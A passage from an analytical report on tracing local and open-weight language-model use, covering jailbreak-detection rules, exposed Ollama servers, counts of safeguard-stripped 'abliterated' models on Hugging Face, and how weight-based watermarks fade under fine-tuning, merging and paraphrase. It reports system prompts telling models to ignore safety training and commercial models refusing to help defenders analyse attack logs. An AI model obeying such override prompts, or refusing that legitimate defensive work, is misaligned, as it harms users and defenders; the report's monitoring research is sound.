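Splunk's add-on shows how little monitoring can do without the text of prompts. One of its sample rules looks for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, by measuring how long answers take. The rule reports any source that makes more than 170 requests within ten minutes, each taking over 30 seconds. Someone who waits for each answer before sending the next prompt can complete only about 20 such requests in that time, so the rule can detect automated attacks but will miss a person typing by hand. It also labels every result "critical", because its severity scale reaches that level at 50 requests, well below the threshold for reporting a source.

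Splunk developed the rule using traffic from an attack-testing tool and acknowledges that response times vary with the model and hardware. The add-on is more useful for showing when a known Ollama installation was busy and which machines sent it requests.

### During the event or after it

A server log can trigger an alert while someone is still using the model. A forensic examination starts only after someone has become suspicious and obtained the machine, and by then any harm may be done. However, it can recover months of conversations from a laptop that never contacted the company's server. The server log is nearly complete for the server's own traffic but contains nothing else, which weakens a safety argument based on the log.

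Recovering prompts and logging them also need different legal grounds. Murtuza assumes that the investigator already has authority to copy the suspect's disk and memory, and argues that the search must stay within the warrant. Logging at a server covers every user continuously, including people nobody suspects, so the GDPR concerns about recording the names of AI tools apply even more strongly to the text of prompts.

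Murtuza compares prompt histories to a private diary and warns that they can reveal even more, since people type medical and financial details and half-formed thoughts that they believe nobody else will read. An investigator looking for stolen source code may come across all of this. In the United States, the "plain view" doctrine lets officers seize evidence of another crime if they find it during a lawful search. Murtuza argues that chat logs complicate this rule because searching them exposes so much unrelated material.

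Employers can limit the exposure of prompts and responses. Splunk notes that the industry treats them like the body of an email, which only certain staff may read. LiteLLM lets an administrator exclude one team's text from its main log while still recording the team's usage and costs. The text can still go to any outside logging tools the company has connected, so an employer that promises a team privacy has to check those too.

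Murtuza refers to the *Daubert* standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Relevant factors include whether others can test the method, and whether it has a known error rate, has passed peer review and is accepted by specialists. The published procedure helps others test the method, but ten prompts per program are too few to estimate an error rate well. Jeong and colleagues' counts for deleted chats are more useful for that, though only for the versions they tested.

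Murtuza also discusses proposed federal rule 707, which would apply a similar standard to evidence generated by machines. To argue that a particular model produced a phishing email, an investigator would need to explain the process with the model's hash, its settings and the prompt. Showing that a particular employee asked for the email is a separate problem, because a chat file shows which account was in use, but another person or program could have used it.

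Anyone with access to a plain text file can edit it. Murtuza therefore recommends that each log entry include a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. This protects the record only if a copy of the latest hash is kept where the laptop's user can't change it. Otherwise, the user could rebuild the whole chain.

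## What outsiders can count: exposed servers and modified models on Hugging Face

Researchers, journalists and regulators can count machines that answer requests from the internet and files that people publish, but they usually can't examine an employee's laptop or log a company's server. Both counts are large and easy to misread.

### Ollama servers that answer strangers

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, so a scanner elsewhere on the internet cannot detect it. A scanner can detect it if the owner changes one setting to allow outside connections, perhaps to use a desktop's model from another device, and no router or firewall blocks them.

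SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for exposed servers running open-weight models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines reachable over the internet) in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts appeared only briefly, and the researchers observed 36% of them exactly once. Another 13%, or about 23,000 machines, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, roughly 240 per machine. The data on these persistent hosts are the most reliable part of the result, because a server that keeps responding for months is unlikely to be a temporary data error. About 5,000 hosts were online 87% of the time on average and had one or two models running.

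An exposed server's replies can include which models are installed, their family and size, how heavily they are quantized, and what they can do. SentinelLABS found that the three most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order, whether it ranked them by observations, hosts or days online. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the quantized formats used 4 bits per weight. Ordinary hardware can run models of this size and precision.

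Some replies also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS treats this count as a minimum because many system prompts were not visible. The replies don't include the users' own questions.

More than 48% of hosts offered tool use. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that the systems are connected to other software, and rates exposed servers with tools as the most serious risk in the study. But a host's reply shows only that its model supports tool calls. The program that sends the prompt normally carries them out, as with the gateways described earlier, so a stranger who prompts such a server may just get back a request to run a tool that the server doesn't have. The 48% is probably closer to an upper limit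 on servers with something dangerous attached than to a count of them.

Strangers can use even a server without tools to generate spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. Such use also complicates any later investigation, since the prompts may have come from someone the owner doesn't know.

### Who owns the servers, and what the sample supports

SentinelLABS could not determine the network type for 16% of hosts under one classification and 19% under another, and it describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share of hosts whose operators outsiders can't name is probably well above a fifth, because knowing the network type doesn't identify the operator. For a host on a home broadband network, outsiders can usually find the broadband company, but only that company can connect the address to a customer.

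The two classifications also differ on where the servers are. In one, 56% of hosts are on fixed telecom networks, which include home broadband. In the other, 32% are on telecom and residential networks and another 32% are with the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both accurate because they group networks differently, but neither gives a firm count of the servers in people's homes. Location matters for enforcement because a cloud company can disconnect a customer's server, while a security team usually has no authority over one it finds in a stranger's house.

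None of this gives an estimate of local use. The scan covers only Ollama servers that their owners exposed to the internet. It found 175,108 hosts over almost ten months, less than 2% of the 10 million monthly developers that Morgan claims for Ollama, though this compares machines with people. If the scan identified hosts by internet address, as scans usually do, it would also have counted a home server with a changing address several times.

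The sample can't be scaled up to estimate all local use, because exposed machines differ from the rest. Many are in data centres and run all day, while a typical laptop is behind a router and in sleep mode at night. For the same reason, the 48% figure for tool use can't be applied to laptops. The study does establish that tens of thousands of servers respond to requests from strangers for months at a time, with no model provider monitoring them.

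### What Hugging Face knows about a model

Published files are much easier to count because a researcher can scan all of them, which nobody could do with the world's laptops. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned every public model repository on the platform on November 26, 2026. A repository is a page holding one model's files and description. The scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, including 226,310 with GGUF files.

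According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, each repository's public record includes the uploader's name, the model's name and purpose, the creation date, tags, likes and downloads. Many records also name a parent, the model from which the uploader made this one, so researchers can draw family trees.

Much of this depends on what uploaders declare. The model card, a page where the uploader describes the model, often has little detail. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models, of which 14% had disclosed training data, 18% had any information about bias and 32% had a specified licence. The parent model, from which a modified model was made, is better documented, at least for models with their safeguards removed. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the firm 10a Labs (2026) traced the original family of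 all but 6.3% of the repositories it collected. But an uploader can name the wrong parent, and checking the claim requires testing the weights.

Download counts are an unreliable measure of use. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts requests for certain files on its own servers and receives no extra information from the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the daily totals given to publishers include repeat downloads by the same person. An automated test that fetches a model every night can add 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to 500 laptops adds one.

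The download counts are also inconsistent over time. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user showed that all-time totals, which should only grow, had fallen from one day to the next. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which uses downloads to measure the adoption of open models, found the historical data prone to large, unexplained swings. Its researchers obtained corrected monthly figures from Hugging Face and, from July 2025, collected their own daily figures. Downloads can still distinguish popular models from obscure ones, but they don't show how many people use a model.

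Publishers on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for a log of individual requests, but the entries are anonymised. Employers whose staff belong to a company account get less detail. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each person downloaded and when they last did so, but not which models they downloaded. An administrator can't tell from this whether an employee who downloaded 40 gigabytes was fetching a translation model or one that someone had altered to answer anything.

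Some uploaders require users to accept conditions before downloading their files. This requirement can link a download to an account. It offers little protection if the uploader is the person who removed the safeguards, and anyone who downloads a file can pass it on.

After the download, the platform's record stays the same whether the user runs the model every day or deletes it unopened.

### Counting models without safeguards

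People who remove a model's trained refusals often tag the result "uncensored" or "abliterated". A third tag, "heretic", comes from Heretic, a tool that automates the removal. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with one of these tags, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to search more than 700,000 language models for uncensored ones. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms in several languages and went through everything that 15 known producers had published, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

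| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to March 2025 | Models identified as uncensored by machine learning | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs, originals | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models from which someone had removed safeguards | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, all | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
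| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

The earliest count is almost twice the latest, although the number of these models was growing throughout, because the counts used different definitions. Counting tags misses models whose uploaders described them in other words, and counting repositories includes many copies of the same weights. The figure of 3,471 is the most useful for estimating how often people remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, although nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. The larger totals are better for estimating how many places on Hugging Face someone could get such a model.

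The sources agree that people are publishing more uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool Heretic came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Hugging Face as a whole also grew, but much more slowly.

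A label also doesn't guarantee that a model behaves as described. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. All of these counts miss models that lost safeguards by accident during routine fine-tuning, because their uploaders had no reason to tag them.

Download figures for modified models are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. A few models pull that average up. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million, so the top ten together account for at least 14% of downloads. The typical model probably had far fewer than 15,000. For local use, a model's size may matter more than its download count. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards.

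### One removal in October

Hugging Face removes some of these models. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had advertised this version for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version with its safeguards removed, under almost the same name but without the words about offensive use. The uploader says this second version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts still offered models openly described as built for cyberattacks, including one supposedly tested on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

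The platform's rules could support either decision. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as archived by ConductAtlas, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The word "designed" is hard to apply to a model whose refusals have been removed. Such a model can be used to write malware, but also to discuss drug doses or write violent fiction, and the person who modified it may have wanted only the fiction. If the platform judges design by the uploader's description, an uploader can comply by changing the description without changing the weights. The October case is consistent with that reading, though one removal can't establish how the moderators decide.

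Hugging Face has the power to go further. The policy, dated April 2025, lets it remove or disable content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas highlights a clause that allows it to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. Hugging Face's older *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the competing concerns in each context. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Outsiders can therefore see part of the process, but not why the company acts on one report and not on another.

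10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies of the 3,471 originals, an average of 2.4 each, mostly on accounts other than the producer's. It concludes that taking down an original does little to reduce supply. This holds for popular models but less clearly for the rest. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. Since 61% of producers published only one model, many originals probably have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove it from the platform.

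Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so action against them would affect far more files than action against any three producers. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. That account had repackaged other people's models, so its disappearance did not affect the originals, which anyone can compress again.

Copies also move between platforms. The scan Faisal describes, which covered all 3.27 million repositories, found five that contained malicious software, including two models advertised as uncensored. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but a copy of one remained available through Ollama. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that Civitai users organised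 an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

### The case for hosting them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, the person who asks the question is responsible for what happens next. Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

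Security work partly supports that defence, because defenders often need a model to examine malicious code or reproduce an attack. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that sells models without refusals, which help security teams but create new risks of misuse. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that an attacker using AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that staff turned to GLM 5.2 after commercial models refused to help analyse the logs. The incident shows that refusals can obstruct defenders, but it is a better argument for open weights than for removing safeguards, since SiliconANGLE describes the model simply as Z.ai's open-weight release.

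Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals find vulnerabilities, and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He objects to the scale, because a public repository offers the finished model to everyone, including people who could not have modified it themselves. He calls it "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, calls abliterated models "certainly problematic" because open-weight models are now almost as capable as the best closed ones. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, in which the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

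Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, particularly because nobody can take back a released model. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove safeguards, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi would like a middle way, in which researchers study how to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

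Hugging Face counts requests for files, so its data can't settle Weidmann's claim about who downloads these models and why. 10a Labs looked for better evidence on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model, and GPT-5 classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. These findings make it hard to dismiss the misuse as hypothetical, but they don't refute Weidmann, because they don't show how many people use each application and criminals have little reason to publish their code.

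The GitHub data are more relevant to Woodward's point about scale. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began months before Heretic multiplied the supply of modified models, while Ollama's model library was becoming easier to use. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Timing alone can't prove that the easier library caused the growth, and models were also improving over the same months. But if developers mostly use what is easiest to install, a platform's decision about whether to host a model affects how much it is used, even when determined people can get it elsewhere.

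## Watermarks trained into released weights

Scans and download counts cover only machines and files, but text written by a local model, such as an email, often reaches other people, and the model's developer may eventually see it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but a detector with a secret key can recognise. If the weights themselves produced the pattern, every copy of the model would mark its text, even on an offline laptop. EU rules on marking AI-generated content have increased interest in this idea. The main difficulty is that people alter weights after downloading them, and some of the most common changes weaken the pattern.

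### How the standard watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

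Before the model picks each token, a function combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The list changes with the previous token, so the selection looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. A bonus of 2, a typical value in experiments, multiplies a green token's odds against any token off the list by e², or about 7.4. The model therefore tends to pick a green token when many words would do, but the bonus changes little when only one continuation makes sense, as in much computer code.

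The detector needs only the text and the key. It works out the green list again at every position and counts how many of the tokens are on it. If *g* is the green share of the vocabulary, *T* the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, unmarked text should contain about *gT* green tokens. The score

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

gives the excess in standard deviations.

If the green share is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is about 4.9, a score that chance would produce in roughly one unmarked text in two million. If fine-tuning halves the excess over 50, the detector counts 65 and z is about 2.4, which chance produces in one unmarked text in 140. Getting back to 4.9 then takes about 800 tokens, four times as many, because z grows with the square root of the length.

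Short texts have the same problem even when the watermark is intact. At the original rate of 40% green tokens, a 50-token message (two or three sentences) also scores only about 2.4. An investigator with sixteen such messages from one account could score them together as one text, provided the same model wrote them all.

A detector also needs a threshold, which is a z of about 2.3 for a false positive rate of 1%. If texts differ only by chance, this detector would find about 99% of 200-token texts with the full mark and 54% of those with half the excess. A moderate weakening of the mark can therefore cause a large drop in recall. At a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold drops to about 1.6 and recall on the same weakened texts rises to 77%. Recall figures from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same false positive rate.

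### From the sampling code into the weights

The bonus is part of the sampling code, the software that draws each token. This works well for a hosted model because the provider runs that software, and Google uses a sampling watermark called SynthID in its products. The weights themselves still produce unmarked probabilities, and a local runtime draws from those with its own sampling code. Someone who downloads the weights and opens them in LM Studio gets unmarked text without trying to remove a watermark.

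To mark the output of an open-weight model, the developer has to change the weights before release. One way is distillation, in which the developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives each possible next token. The teacher is the original model with the green-list bonus added, so the student learns which tokens to favour after each previous token. Ordinary sampling from the student then produces marked text that the original detector can still identify.

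The other way is to edit the weights directly. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small amount of random noise to one layer of the model and keep the noise as the secret key. To test a text *y*, the detector uses the original model to calculate how changing each weight in that layer would make the text more or less probable. This list of effects is the gradient, ∇ log p(y). The detector then measures how well it lines up with the secret noise ξ, whose standard deviation is σ:

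ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log p(y)‖)

If the noisy model wrote the text, the noise tends to point in directions that make the text more probable, and ψ is usually positive. For text from any other source, the noise is a random direction, and ψ follows a standard normal distribution. The developer can therefore set the false positive rate exactly. Block and colleagues stress this because unreliable detectors have led teachers to wrongly accuse students of cheating, and one such accusation resulted in a lawsuit against a Massachusetts school.

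GaussMark also detected longer texts more often, on all three models in the study. Phi-3.5-Mini was the hardest to mark; its instruction training had made its wording more predictable. The noise did little damage to the models' performance. On a school mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61% with the mark and 63% without it, while the other two models scored slightly higher with it. Block and colleagues had chosen the layer and the amount of noise partly to keep such scores from changing much.

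In *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025), the developer starts with GaussMark's noise and then trains the model further. The training rewards text that scores highly on the detector and penalises drift from good writing, with human text or a stronger model as the standard. The paper compares several watermarks on 500 news-article continuations of 200 tokens each. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B at a false positive rate of 1%. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a lower figure usually means more fluent writing.

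| Watermark | Where it sits | Recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.92 |
| SynthID | Sampling code | 98.6% | 5.05 |
| Distilled green list | Weights | 76.2% | 5.54 |
| GaussMark | Weights | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| MarkTune | Weights | 96.4% | 5.04 |

As long as nobody changes the model, a watermark in the weights can work almost as well as one in the sampling code, while reducing fluency by about the same amount. Making the watermark survive changes to the model is harder.

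### What ordinary changes do to the mark

Gloaguen and colleagues call this property durability and tested it systematically in 2025. They mainly tested the routine changes people make when they edit existing models. Hugging Face hosted almost 200,000 such edited versions at the time.

The team marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, changed each marked model, and had it write 100 news article continuations, each 200 tokens long. The table shows recall for two of the marks at a false positive rate of 5%, so these figures can't be compared with the ones above.

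| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merging with 90% unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
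| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

With 100 texts per test, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but the differences in the overall pattern are much larger. Quantization and pruning barely affect the marks, since both methods shrink the model while trying to preserve its output. This helps monitoring on laptops, where most large models run in quantized form. Merging the marked model with the original dilutes the mark, and at 90% original, the distilled mark's 4% detection rate is no better than chance.

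Fine-tuning damages the watermark more than any other everyday change because it trains the model to imitate new text that has no watermark. Losing the mark doesn't make the writing worse, so a user would have no reason to notice. After 2,500 steps on web text, the perplexity of the model with the distilled mark had fallen from 6.6 to 5.5.

LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on mathematics, recall for the distilled watermark was still 99%, but 2,500 steps on web text cut it to 52%.

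The results for mathematics make the watermarks look more durable than they are, because Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics but tested them on news. When they tested the same models on answers to mathematics questions, none of the watermarks held up. A company that fine-tunes a model on its support tickets will mostly use it to answer support tickets, where the watermark would be weakest.

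More training on marked text makes the watermark more durable, up to a point. In a second experiment, with the much smaller GPT-2, the team increased the distillation data from about 40 million tokens to about 9 billion. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text rose from 47% to 63%. On the mathematics data it rose from 48% to 81%, or to 91% for a model that had learned from the marked teacher from the start of its training. But the watermark was more durable in a model that stopped after about a seventh of the data than in those that continued. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that the approach would be expensive for large models and that results from GPT-2 may not carry over to them.

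When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA fine-tuning, MarkTune's watermark also faded, about as fast as the others, but it stayed detectable for longer because it started out stronger.

### Practising for a merge

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, July 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. People merge models to combine skills, such as German and mathematics, or to recover general abilities lost in fine-tuning. The study simulates merging during distillation to help the watermark survive it.

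At each training step, the program creates a temporary model by mixing the current weights θ with the unmarked original θ₀:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The program picks α at random between 0.1 and 1, so the mixture sometimes contains only a tenth of the marked model. It then measures how far the mixture's probabilities are from those of the marked teacher and adjusts θ to reduce the gap. The developer releases θ, which has been trained to carry a mark that is still detectable after dilution. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way took about 48 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for standard distillation.

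The team then fine-tuned watermarked models on German and on mathematics and merged the two resulting models in equal parts. Each figure in the table comes from about 500 texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Language or subject of the text | Standard distillation | Merge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | English | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuned on German | German | 14.0% | 17.1% |
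| Fine-tuned on mathematics | Mathematics | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| The two fine-tuned models merged | English | 34.8% | 47.0% |
| The two fine-tuned models merged | German | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| The two fine-tuned models merged | Mathematics | 8.3% | 53.0% |

The method helps the watermark survive merging. For German text, the merged model's mark was even easier to detect than that of either fine-tuned parent, the better of which reached 39.8%. This is probably because merging dilutes what each parent learned separately, whereas both parents share the mark. The gain also held for merging methods that the training had not included.

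It barely helps the mark survive fine-tuning, however. After fine-tuning but before any merge, the two kinds of mark were within about three points of each other in the table, and the detector missed at least three-quarters of the texts in the new subject with either one. Even after the merge, the detector missed about half of the English texts.

Scharff and colleagues also merged a smaller watermarked model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, in equal parts with its unwatermarked original. Recall was 27.4% with standard distillation and 44.8% with merge training. Merge training helped two other distilled watermarks on the Llama model more, raising their recall after an equal merge from 7% and 2% to nearly 90%. GaussMark's recall fell from 89% to 34% after an equal merge, and nobody has yet adapted merge training to it.

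The watermark reduced text quality substantially by one measure. The perplexity of the model's English text rose from 3.81 without a watermark to 5.39 with standard distillation and to 5.69, a 49% increase, with merge training. Scharff and colleagues describe the loss as limited, and the benchmarks partly support them. General knowledge scores fell by about one point, but school mathematics scores fell from 85.0% to 81.9%, which a developer competing on leaderboards might not accept. GaussMark raised perplexity only to 4.06 in the same study, but its recall was lower from the start.

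### OpenStamp

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) describes a way to build green lists into the weights without retraining the whole model. The method changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for each token.

OpenStamp prepares 254 green lists in advance. The edited layer picks among them according to the meaning of the text so far, where the standard watermark uses the exact previous token. Passages with similar meanings therefore tend to favour the same words, which should help the mark survive light rewording. The choice is a blend of several lists, so counting the tokens on one list misses part of the signal. The detector instead compares how probable each token is under the marked model and under the original, and averages the difference over the text:

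LLR = (1/T) Σ log [p_marked(token) / p_original(token)]

Counting green tokens detected 86% of OpenStamp texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while this likelihood comparison detected all of them. The comparison also improved recall for each older watermark the team tried it on.

Bakshi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B using 500 continuations of 200 tokens each, and averaged most results over three runs. They also applied two common changes, quantization and instruction tuning (teaching a model to follow requests). The table gives recall for Llama-2-7B at a false positive rate of 1%. The "fixed list" is an older weight edit that favours the same tokens everywhere.

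| Watermark | Unchanged | 4-bit quantization | Instruction tuning, news text | Instruction tuning, answers to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Fixed list | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled green list | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

The last column matters most, because people tune a model on requests so they can give it requests. In that column, OpenStamp kept about 70% recall on Llama-2-7B but only 45% on Mistral-7B. The fixed list did as well or better on both models, but it has other weaknesses. It adds a component that ordinary models lack, and its pattern is easier to work out because it favours the same tokens everywhere. The distilled mark's result varied widely between runs, so 9% is only a rough figure.

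The marks in this experiment survived tuning on news text far better than the distilled marks in the July study, where recall on English text fell to about 35% at the same false positive rate. Part of the gap may come from LoRA, which Bakshi and colleagues used and which also weakened marks less in the 2025 tests. The base models and training data differed too, so the two studies don't show that one mark is three times as durable as the other.

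Detection rates differ between studies even when the model is unchanged. For the distilled green list on Llama-2-7B, with 200-token news texts and a false positive rate of 1%, Zhao and colleagues report 58% recall and Bakshi and colleagues 98.6%. The studies probably differ in the strength of the mark. A larger bonus makes the pattern easier to detect but the writing less natural, and Zhao and colleagues chose settings for each method that did little damage to quality. The fairest evidence for OpenStamp's advantage comes from Bakshi and colleagues' comparison of the methods at similar perplexity. OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of texts, the fixed list about 87%, and GaussMark and the distilled list between 45% and 55%.

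OpenStamp also reduces fluency. On four newer models, it raised perplexity by 15% for Olmo-3-7B, 16% for phi-4, 21% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for the small SmolLM2-1.7B. Llama-2-7B's scores on three reasoning and reading benchmarks did not change measurably. These tests don't measure whether people enjoy reading the text, and none of these studies asked them.

A more serious limitation of OpenStamp's detector is that its typical score on unmarked text depends on where the text came from, so the score is not a formal statistical test. The team set the threshold using 500 passages of human-written news, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to five passages. The paper also reports results at rates of 0.1% and lower, which deserve less weight because 0.1% of 500 is half a passage. A developer would need to recalibrate the detector before using it on student essays or business emails. GaussMark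 detects fewer watermarked texts, but its false positive rate holds for any author and any subject.

OpenStamp also works only if the original weights stay private, since comparing them with the marked ones would reveal the pattern. It therefore can't help with models that are already public. Bakshi and colleagues released marked versions of four popular open-weight models, but these are best seen as demonstrations because people can still download the unmarked originals.

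### What a surviving mark reveals

Suppose a company receives a phishing email and sends it to a model's developer, whose detector finds strong evidence of the watermark. The email probably came from the marked model or from a derived model that kept the mark. The result doesn't identify the person who ran the model or the machine it ran on. It also doesn't show what the person intended, because the same pattern appears in harmless text such as birthday invitations.

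A watermark could narrow the search if each customer's copy had a different key. Zhao and colleagues tested text from one marked model against other keys and found detection rates close to the chosen false positive rate, so the detector seldom confused one key with another. A developer could use this for a few business customers with private copies, but it offers little for a public download, where everyone gets the same file.

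Whether the text even "probably" came from the marked model depends on how common that model's output is. If the model wrote 100 out of 10,000 emails, a detector with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 98 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 50% of the flagged emails are false positives. If fine-tuning has reduced recall to 17%, as it did for German text in the July study, that share rises to 85%.

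A negative result is even less informative. The email may have come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model that someone had fine-tuned, or it may be too short for the detector to find a mark. Rewriting also weakens the signal. When another model paraphrased the texts, OpenStamp's recall fell to 91% on Llama-2-7B and 79% on Mistral-7B, the best results in that comparison. Heavier paraphrasing hid most marked texts from every detector that Zhao and colleagues tried. Someone trying to remove a mark can damage it more than ordinary use does, and anyone who wants unmarked text can choose an unmarked model. Watermarks are therefore much better suited to tracing careless or innocent use than to catching someone who expects a check.

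Computer code is hard to watermark with most of these methods because it leaves few free choices of wording. In tests on Python at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, GaussMark detected 29% of texts from Llama-2-7B and the distilled green list detected 13%. OpenStamp detected 92%, though its threshold at that false positive rate is uncertain. Code from a local model is more likely than a chat to end up in a shared repository, where an employer could scan it.

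That scan would still need the developer's help. Detecting a GaussMark or OpenStamp watermark requires the secret key and the original model, so an employer would have to send its code to the developer or persuade the developer to share the detector. The green-list detector needs only the key, but a developer has good reason to keep the key private too.

Someone with the detection key also has to obtain the text. The employee who asks a local model to find security flaws in her company's source code can read the answer on her screen and close the window, so even a perfect watermark would go undetected. Developers can also identify a copy of a model by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt, but they need to be able to query the model. Detecting a watermark requires only the text, which is an advantage once the text is public.

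## Telling whether a model is a modified copy of another

An employer may find model weights on a laptop, or a developer may suspect that a rival's model is a renamed copy of its own. Both want to trace the origin of a model, rather than of a piece of text as in watermark detection. The methods they can use depend on whether they have the weights or can only send the model prompts.

### Hashes and signed manifests

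Checking is easiest when an organisation has both the suspect file and the published original. It can then compare their hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so a match means the suspect file is an exact copy, and any safety tests of the original apply to it too.

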